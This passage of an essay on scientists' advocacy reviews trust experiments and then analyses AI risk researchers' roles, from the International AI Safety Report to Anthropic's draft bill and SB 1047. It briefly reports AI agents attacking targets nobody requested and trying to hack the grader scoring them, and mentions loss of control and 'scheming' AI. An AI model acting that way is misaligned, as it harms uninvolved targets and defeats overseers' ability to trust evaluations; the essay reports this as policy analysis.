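Both changes were small compared with how widely people's answers varied. The standard deviation, which measures that spread, was about 1.4 points, so the loss over flu shots was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation and the gain over solar panels about a fifth. A fall of a quarter would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 40th from the bottom.

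Controversy alone doesn't explain the results. Participants thought the climate regulation was almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, yet advocating it did not reduce Wilson's credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that the flu shots mattered more because the law would apply to every reader's body, whereas few people plan to build on the coast. This is a guess, since the policies differed in many other ways, but it fits the data better than a general dislike of advocacy.

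Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), however, found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. *Preregistration*, the published plan for a large experiment on trust in climate scientists, cites this result. A review led by Samuel Finnerty, described in Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility. Mixed results are to be expected if the effect of advocacy depends on the policy and the audience.

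### Open advocates and readers' expectations

Van Sebille and colleagues tested two of Pielke's roles, the science arbiter and the issue advocate. In January 2025 they gave each of 996 Dutch adults one of two texts about replacing garden tiles with plants. The science arbiter's text contained only facts. The issue advocate's text added lines such as "get rid of those garden tiles!" and "As a scientist, I believe that…". In it, the invented author, Professor Ben van Weel, also said he had removed the tiles from his own garden.

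The advocate scored slightly higher than the arbiter, averaging 5.3 out of 7 against 5.1, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted no difference. Both texts had the title "Removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for climate", so even the arbiter's text strongly hinted that removing tiles was a good idea.

The experiment measured the same nine qualities as the one by Beall and colleagues, and the average of those qualities combines competence with kindness. The advocate gained most on sensitivity, while his ratings for expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not clearly change. That matters for someone giving a warning, because a reader can think a scientist is caring without becoming more confident that the scientist is right.

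Van Weel was a fairly open advocate. He made clear when he was giving his own opinion and admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate. Dr Wilson was less open when he called for a law requiring everyone to have a flu shot. He justified the law by saying that research showed "this simple and inexpensive action" to be effective, but he did not mention that the law would force people to accept a medical treatment, or say why he thought this was justified. His argument is close to stealth advocacy under the three-part test for statements.

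These results are weak evidence that readers reward openness, because gardens are much less controversial than compulsory vaccination and van Weel's text was also more personal than the arbiter's. In a proper test, the same scientist would recommend the same policy openly to some readers and present it as a finding of science to others.

Other results suggest that surprise does some of the damage. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who first led people to believe either that climate scientists mostly try to inform the public or that they mostly try to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust among people who expected information, but raised it among people who expected persuasion. In the work by Beall and colleagues, readers who thought Wilson wanted to persuade them did not find him less credible on any of the four topics. They found him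 less credible if they thought he wanted to promote himself, and more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public. (The researchers didn't control what readers thought about his motives, so a favourable view of Wilson could have come first.)

If surprise is harmful, a scientist who admits to advocacy from the start should lose less trust than one who is exposed later. This somewhat supports Pielke's advice that advocates declare themselves, although his reasons are different.

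### Political opponents

In the Dutch experiment, people who worried about climate change found the advocate more credible than the arbiter, while people who didn't worry found him slightly less credible. The advocate was more credible on average because most participants were fairly worried. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives thought less of Wilson whether or not he advocated anything, so avoiding recommendations would not have won them over.

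The largest losses of credibility came when a scientific institution took sides in an election. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect in the summer of 2021 on 1,536 Trump supporters and 2,349 Biden supporters. Half of each group read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

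The table shows how far the endorsement moved each group's answers, in standard deviations. Bold again marks changes unlikely to arise by chance.

| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed when it gives advice | **−0.85** | **+0.11** |
| *Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues | **−0.63** | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed when they give advice | **−0.13** | +0.05 |
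| US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | **−0.16** | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Biden would have handled Covid better than Trump in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 20th from the bottom. That fall is more than three times the effect of Wilson's support for compulsory flu shots. The loss also spread, to a much smaller degree, to scientists who had nothing to do with the endorsement. Zhang suggests that it might not have spread so far if a less famous journal had made the endorsement.

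Gains among Biden supporters did little to offset the losses among Trump supporters. On the question of whether *Nature* is well informed, it would take the gains of nearly eight Biden supporters to balance the loss from one Trump supporter, so average trust would hold steady only if Biden supporters made up about 89% of the audience. This kind of advocacy would hurt a scientist who needs votes from both parties, for instance to pass a treaty, more than one who needs only the party already on their side.

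Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure it had. Zhang interprets this as a sign that they learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it, rather than just being annoyed by a reminder of politics. If so, a source's first political statement damages its credibility the most, because people who already regard the source as political learn less from the next one.

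*When scientific journals take sides during an election*, in The Conversation, describes a separate study of scientific journals' endorsements of Biden. That study also found a drop in trust in science, most clearly among conservatives. Pielke cites Zhang's experiment in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* as evidence that such advocacy does harm. The experiment is good evidence for his concern about institutions, but much weaker evidence about an individual who argues for a policy. Endorsing a candidate means opposing the choice of about half the country, whereas a carbon tax or an arms treaty can have supporters in both parties.

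Zhang thinks his results are compatible with Kotcher's. He uses a scale proposed by Donner, which runs from plain statements of fact to calls for particular political tactics, with the risk to credibility rising toward the tactics end. Urging people to vote for someone is near that end. The Dutch result suggests that the risk doesn't rise steadily, because a little advocacy made the scientist slightly more credible.

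### From trust to belief and support

Zhang measured both trust and belief, so his experiment helps test whether people who trust a scientist less also believe the finding less, as opponents of advocacy often assume. After the questions about trust, he showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were about as likely as those who had not to believe in the consensus and in human-caused climate change. The data don't rule out a small fall in belief in climate change, of up to about 0.14 standard deviations.

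A simple calculation shows why belief may sometimes survive a loss of trust. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the dam is unsafe. The resident also thinks that an impartial engineer would give a warning about 90% of unsafe dams and 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a warning from such an engineer raises the resident's estimate to

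(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

If the resident learns that the engineer has long wanted to drain the reservoir, and decides that such a person would also warn about 45% of safe dams, the same warning raises the estimate only to 33%. But if ten other engineers had already inspected the dam, the resident could ignore this one and lose very little information.

By 2021 most Americans had heard about climate change from many sources, so their trust in *Nature* made little difference. Advocacy could do more harm when a finding is new and people have heard about it from only one group, as was largely true of nuclear winter in late 1983. None of these experiments tested such a finding.

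Distrust can also make people less likely to look at evidence. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, from a choice of sources. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. This is one of the few measures in this research that records what people chose to do rather than how they rated someone.

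Advocates may hope to win support for a policy, but there is little sign that they did. *Nature*'s endorsement did not clearly change anyone's opinion of the candidates, even on its main subjects, the pandemic and the use of science. In the Dutch experiment, people who read the advocate's text were no more likely overall to feel that they should do something about their own gardens. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, who welcomed Kotcher's findings, told Eos that it is "a different question" whether a credible scientist's statement changes people's attitudes.

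So advocacy can leave a scientist's credibility intact and still achieve nothing. But these were single short texts, whereas campaigns rely on repetition, news coverage and organisation. An experiment of this kind could easily miss an effect that builds up over years.

### What people want from scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, conducted between November 2022 and August 2023, that asked about advocacy directly, without an example. Roughly half agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, about a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed, and 23% disagreed. Responses were similar on whether scientists should be more involved in policymaking, with 21% disagreeing. Far more people, 83%, agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science.

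In an earlier survey, published in 2021, Cologna and a different group of colleagues asked about climate scientists in particular. Van Sebille and colleagues report that 74% of people in the United States and 70% in Germany thought these scientists should advocate for specific climate policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. Perhaps people still believe an advocate who they accept has taken a side.

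People who support advocacy by scientists in principle may not support it in a particular case. *An anchor in troubled times* describes German surveys in which the share of people who thought political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019, when the question was about climate change, to 81% in April 2020, when it was about Covid. But the share who thought scientists should stay out of politics also rose.

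Cologna and colleagues found that people on the right and conservatives were less favourable to scientists' involvement in policymaking, and that people who already trusted scientists were much more favourable. A scientist who cites these surveys as permission to advocate is therefore relying mainly on the approval of people who were already inclined to listen. In the United States and several European countries, conservatives trust scientists less, but most of the 68 countries surveyed showed no credible link between politics and trust, and in some, people on the right trusted scientists more. The results of an American experiment may therefore not predict well how people elsewhere will respond to a scientist's warning.

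### Organised opponents and drastic policies

In ordinary politics, people who read a scientist's recommendation often hear from opponents too. The experiments' fictional scientists, Dr Wilson and Professor van Weel, faced no opponents. Because they were invented, nobody could search their past statements for mistakes or accuse them of seeking fame, and no official with Richard Perle's experience answered them. Beall and colleagues list the absence of any opposing message as a weakness of their design. In the nuclear winter debate, critics such as Seitz used the campaign itself as part of their argument.

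Zhang's experiment probably comes closest to showing what an organised opponent could do. His participants learned months after the election that *Nature* had endorsed Biden, which many Trump supporters had not expected. A critic who tells an audience about a scientist's politics informs them in much the same way. Zhang notes that conservative news outlets had reported the journals' endorsements widely. But his results measure the effect of learning about an endorsement, not how much damage this one did across the country, where many people never heard of it.

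He also questioned each person only once, so the loss of trust may have faded within days or lasted for years. The Dutch researchers did not follow up with their readers either. They suggest that frequent advocacy by many climate scientists might eventually raise credibility, but it could equally well convince doubters that the whole field has taken a side.

None of these experiments tested a warning about nuclear war, AI or human extinction. The closest are Wilson's articles on flu, severe weather and climate change. Even his version without a recommendation raised an alarm by telling readers that the danger was worse than people had believed. The results therefore show what happens when a scientist adds a policy recommendation to an alarm, but not whether the alarm itself reduces trust, as it might if the disaster seemed far-fetched.

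The policies people propose to prevent catastrophe also tend to be more drastic than tax rebates for solar panels. Cutting nuclear arsenals by 90% or stopping the development of some kinds of AI would affect everybody, and many people would consider such measures dangerous or costly. In that respect they are more like compulsory flu shots, which made Wilson less credible when he advocated them. But that loss was modest, since subtracting 0.38 from his average score across the whole experiment, about 5.8 out of 8, would still leave him well above the middle of the scale.

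## Which roles do AI risk researchers play?

AI risk researchers work in universities, non-profits and the companies that build AI. Some publish measurements, some advise governments, and some campaign for drastic policies such as a ban on certain kinds of AI. Sagan did most of the public arguing for his team, whereas hundreds of people argue publicly about AI, many of them for rival policies. Several of the best-known people speak in more than one role.

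### The warnings and the disagreement

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of AI into three groups. People may misuse AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. AI systems may malfunction, and in the worst case people may lose control of them. The spread of AI may disrupt society, for instance by changing the labour market. Some of these harms have already happened, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

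Loss of control attracted more attention in 2026 after an incident involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

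To forecast a takeover of the internet from the observed attacks, Amodei has to assume that agents will become much more capable while remaining as badly behaved. Scientists studying nuclear winter could calculate how much sunlight would pass through a given amount of smoke. Nobody has a comparable formula for the chance of losing control of an AI system, so forecasts depend heavily on judgement.

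Those judgements differ widely. In 2025, the AI news site The Decoder found deep divisions in the field. Some people focused on threats to human existence, while others thought such warnings were exaggerated or even strategic. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They take the danger seriously but worry that a close-knit group who expect AI to go rogue will read too much into its behaviour. Researchers who share the fear of catastrophe also disagree about what to do.

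### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began when world leaders at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the project.

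The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its writers had full discretion over the content, so neither the governments that supported the work nor the AI companies that reviewed drafts could insist on changes.

The project deals with disagreement partly by including people with opposing views. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned of catastrophe, were senior advisers. So was Arvind Narayanan. He and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, the writers describe a range of possibilities. For example, they consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

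Governments deciding when to make policy face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Here too, Bengio and colleagues leave governments to judge which mistake would be worse.

This is mostly a science arbiter's work. The experts answered governments' questions about what AI can do, what the risks are and how people can manage them. The chapter on managing risk comes closer to brokering, because it covers many measures, including technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient. But no chapter compares possible laws or treaties. A full broker would set out the likely consequences of a ban, a licensing system, voluntary commitments and no new rules.

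Some readers find recommendations in the report anyway. IISD, a think tank that covers sustainable development, says the experts recommend layering several approaches to risk management. The experts also write that people must manage the risks effectively for AI to reach its full potential. Both statements narrow the options slightly, but a minister could accept them and still choose between strict licensing and voluntary commitments.

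The choice of subject involves a larger value judgement. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It states this openly and gives reasons, including that a United Nations panel has a wider remit. But a minister who worries more about biased algorithms than about rogue agents will get less help from the new edition.

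### Bengio as chair and campaigner

Outside the project, Bengio argues for particular policies. He told AFP that AI needs guardrails similar to the controls on nuclear arms (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe and trustworthy AI. It has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to the same article.

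He made more detailed demands in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026. He wants governments to license the most advanced AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would also have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.

Under the three-part test, the speech is open issue advocacy. Bengio narrows the options and does not present his demands as findings. He also states some of the values behind them, including his fears for his children and grandson and his belief that everyone should share in decisions that affect everyone.

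He gives less support for some of the other bridging premises. He doesn't mention what licensing would cost or which benefits of AI it might delay. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety in advance is like forbidding a dam's owner to fill the reservoir until independent engineers have approved the dam. That may well be sensible, but it depends on how much the town needs the water and how much proof the engineers demand.

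The speech also differs from the report on timing. In February, Bengio and his co-writers described the dangers of acting too early as well as too late. In September he told the Security Council, "we must act now", and mentioned only the dangers of delay. The incidents of the intervening months may justify the change, but choosing which side of a dilemma to emphasise is acceptable for an advocate and not for an arbiter.

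One person can hold both roles, as Pielke did when he campaigned for a carbon tax while serving on an expert committee. Bengio keeps them fairly separate. According to a disclaimer in the report, it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views, and he didn't mention the report in his speech. The many contributors with other opinions also limit his influence. But according to the same disclaimer, he has ultimate responsibility for the report and oversaw it from beginning to end. An opponent of licensing could reasonably wonder whether he affected its scope or emphasis.

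Even if he didn't, his campaigning could make some governments trust the report less, much as *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in other scientists. Officials who dislike Bengio's policies could also use them as an excuse to dismiss the report, as some did with nuclear winter. A co-chair who opposed licensing would probably reassure them more than a disclaimer does.

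### The open letters

Three open letters show how the same fears can lead to an alarm or to a recommendation:

| Letter | What the signatories want | What this rules out | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement on extinction risk (2023)** | The world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Ignoring the danger | Raising an alarm |
| **Call on superintelligence (2025)** | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Continuing to develop it in the meantime, even under strict rules | Issue advocate |
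| **Researchers' letter (October 2026)** | An international body to enforce safety standards, and public disclosure of AI breaches | Leaving safety entirely to companies or national governments | Issue advocate, with much of the detail left open |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 2023 statement, which is one sentence long. It named no policy, so people who wanted different policies could sign it, as Bengio and Amodei both did.

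The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised the 2025 call for a ban and launched it on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly more capable than humans. They want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio and Hinton among the first to sign, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

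The signatories openly call for a policy, so they are not stealth advocates. But their short text leaves out some important values. They don't explain why a ban would be worth delaying whatever benefits superintelligence could bring, such as medical discoveries.

The first condition could also draw scientists further into politics. If a ban depended on scientific consensus, companies that wanted to end it would have a strong reason to promote experts who thought superintelligence was safe, and supporters of the ban would have a reason to promote experts who doubted it. Adler pointed out that the US Clean Air Act creates a similar incentive. The requirement for public support would at least prevent experts from ending the ban on their own.

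About 400 researchers signed the 2026 letter (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, connects the demand for disclosure with several recent cybersecurity incidents. The case for disclosure needs fewer premises to connect the evidence to the policy than the case for a ban on superintelligence. Disclosure is probably less burdensome, and people who disagree about the size of the danger can all use the information. An international enforcement body is harder to justify, because its supporters also have to explain why governments would obey it.

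### Treaty campaigners and evaluators

Some organisations exist largely to promote one kind of policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded 25 years ago, used to focus on technical research. In November 2025 its researchers proposed a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to catch violations.

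MIRI is clearly an issue advocate. A draft treaty is more useful to critics than a slogan, because it contains some of the bridging premises in a form they can examine. An expert on chips can ask whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre, and an economist can estimate what the limits would cost.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, also wants a pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the best course is to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland says development should resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

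Amodei shares many of Lifland's fears but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe. Part of the disagreement is about time. If the extra time researchers need to make advanced AI safe is shorter than the American lead over China, the United States can slow down alone and still finish first. If it is longer, the United States needs China to slow down too, or it must accept either more danger or the loss of its lead.

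Lifland thinks *T* is many years and *L* is much shorter, so he centres his plan on an international agreement. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a slowdown of a year or two by the United States alone would use up the lead. His plan therefore depends on slowing China as well, and he calls for cooperation with China and continued controls on chip exports. He and Lifland are both open advocates, and much of their dispute is about facts that neither can yet establish.

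Other organisations mostly publish measurements. METR, a non-profit, evaluates what the most advanced AI models can do and investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Measuring whether a model can complete a task doesn't narrow policy options, so METR acts as a pure scientist, or as an arbiter when a government or company has asked for the result.

An organisation like this may still have an interest in policy. Amodei names METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wants inside every leading AI company, and a law that required them would create more work for METR and its competitors. Transformer also describes close ties between evaluators and the people they evaluate. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and some of its staff came from organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the research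 on AI risk. According to Transformer's sources, people generally handle these relationships in good faith. (Its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to the same circle, so it was criticising a community that supports it.)

Such ties give readers a reason to ask for the method and data, and to prefer results that an unconnected group has replicated, but they don't turn a measurement into advocacy.

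### Researchers and executives at AI companies

Researchers at AI companies face pressure over what they publish, even before they decide whether to be advocates. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

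If these accounts are typical, a company's published research will tend to understate the risks, even when every paper is accurate. Each researcher may behave as a pure scientist, but the company decides which findings the public sees.

Many people have the opposite suspicion about executives, that they exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful. Quartz wrote that an essay on AI risk that Amodei published in January 2026 also read like a "positioning statement". In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour. This is the right kind of answer, because outside evidence doesn't depend on the executive's motives.

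Amodei moved from warnings to detailed proposals in autumn 2026. His September essay recommended placing evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he suggested five elements for a law:

- companies would assess the risks of their models
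- companies would have to test their models and submit to audits
- outside evaluators would work inside companies, with access like that of employees
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI
- the law would control the pace at which companies advance the most capable models.

Amodei makes clear that these proposals are his own. He wants AI to cure diseases quickly, partly because his father died of one that became curable a few years later, and he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. Under the three-part test, he is an open issue advocate, and he states his values more fully than the signatories of the 2025 call did.

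Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This optimistic premise is important because someone who thought careful companies would probably fail anyway would have little reason to prefer pacing to a pause.

### Commercial interest

Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. This doesn't make him a stealth advocate like Pielke's paid doctor, because Anthropic's interest is public knowledge and he doesn't claim to offer only technical advice. But knowing about that interest doesn't let listeners judge how much it has influenced him.

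It isn't clear which policy would be best for Anthropic. Regulation costs money and can delay products, but a rule that binds every leading company would stop competitors from overtaking a cautious one. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Terry (2026) stresses in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own rules on all the leading companies.

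A safety-minded executive would want common rules because slowing down alone might only let someone less careful take the lead. A purely commercial executive whose company was ahead would also want such rules, to protect its position. Amodei's proposal is therefore weak evidence about his motives.

Amodei's behaviour when the two motives conflict is better evidence. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, with no guarantee that its rivals would wait. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. The delay probably cost the company something, but it may also have helped it commercially, since better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

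Companies in the same business don't always want the same laws. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about a Massachusetts bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Commercial interest therefore can't fully explain the companies' positions, unless the bill would affect their businesses in very different ways.

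### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. The draft is a rare example of what a company that warns of catastrophe asks for in private.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

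Critics of Anthropic's draft bill preferred the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim thought the draft read as if business interests had won out over concern for safety, though he preferred some of its provisions to FRONTIER's, including those on security and on AI systems that escape containment.

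The rules for the court show how a legal text can contain value judgements without stating them. Before blocking a model, the court would have to consider the harm to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the dam example, the judge would have to consider the harm from draining the reservoir but not the expected harm from a flood. The omission is partly offset because the government would first have to prove a grave and imminent danger. But an enormous danger that was only moderately likely, or a year away, might not meet that test.

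Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports a revenue test of $500 million and a threshold for computing power. These details suggest that the bill was aimed at large developers, which fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors. There is better support for the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

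Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft turned the company's published proposals into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He added that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill needn't contain everything a company wants, but thinks choosing such a weak starting point was itself a bad sign.

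Amodei later conceded part of the criticism. In a post of 7 December, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he said Anthropic shouldn't have presented the document as a seemingly complete bill and had written the section on state laws too broadly. He defended the company's record, including its role in the debate over California's SB 1047, as a pragmatic attempt to get the strictest rules that could pass. He also promised that Anthropic would support his five elements, with federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

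Circulating the draft was issue advocacy, but not stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense, because nobody could mistake a bill for a scientific finding. The lawmakers who received it also presumably knew where it came from. The problem was that the draft was secret, so other researchers and the public couldn't challenge its premises until someone leaked it, even though Anthropic was telling the public that the danger was growing. Comparing a company's private drafts with its public warnings is one of the few ways to check whether the company asks for what its own account of the danger seems to require. The October draft fell well short of what the danger described in Amodei's essays seems to call for.

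## Has lobbying weakened the case made by AI risk researchers?

Two years before Politico published Anthropic's draft, AI risk researchers campaigned openly for a California bill called SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents attacked the researchers' motives as well as the bill, so the episode gives some evidence of how lobbying affected the credibility of their warnings.

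### What SB 1047 required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to:

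- protect the model from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, all before training it
- test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers without retaliation.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

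The bill's size threshold was partly a guess. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to reach it. They thought it possible but unlikely that ChatGPT's model could cause a critical harm, and admitted that models above the threshold might be harmless. The committee therefore amended the bill to let officials revise the threshold from 2027.

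### What each side presented as science

On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but said that, as experts, they were confident the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. They relied on the same expertise for both claims. How probable the risks are is a question about AI, but whether they are significant enough to require testing depends on what testing costs and how much danger people will accept.

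The four professors also dismissed as "false" the claim that the bill would hamper innovation and drive startups out of the state. They had a good reply about direct costs, because few startups could spend $100 million on training a model. But small companies often build on large companies' models, and none of the four had special authority on how the bill would affect these small companies. The professors also wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. This argument was weak, because a company has to pay for audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

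A number of employees of AI companies also supported the bill, though OpenAI opposed it. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they said their companies could feasibly test models for severe harms. The employees' claim was closer to their own work than the professors' claims about startups were to theirs.

The most influential scientific opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. In an opinion article for Fortune magazine (2024), she argued that developers couldn't predict every use of their models, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, in which anyone can download a model and build on it. She also predicted that the bill would "cripple" academic research. These are forecasts about economics and behaviour, but Li states them as facts and gives no figures. Her complaint that the bill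 ignored bias and deepfakes is a judgement about which harms the law should address.

Readers could check whether Li's fear about the kill switch was justified. The committee had said in June that developers would have to shut down only the models they controlled, but its summary of the draft applied that limit to modified copies and not to the original model. The final text, which came three weeks after Li's article, applied it to both. Li's fear therefore had some basis in the earlier wording, though much less by the time of the vote. Marcus replied to her other point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, saying that the bill asked for reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, which doesn't require anyone to predict every use.

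In *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, 228 people asked Newsom for regulation "grounded in evidence" but gave no evidence for their own prediction that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association, said the bill addressed "theoretical harms" while the damage to innovation would be "all too real". In 2024, both the harms and the damage were forecasts. AI agents have since attacked real targets without instructions, which makes one of the harms less theoretical. Nobody can test whether SB 1047 would have damaged innovation, because the bill never took effect.

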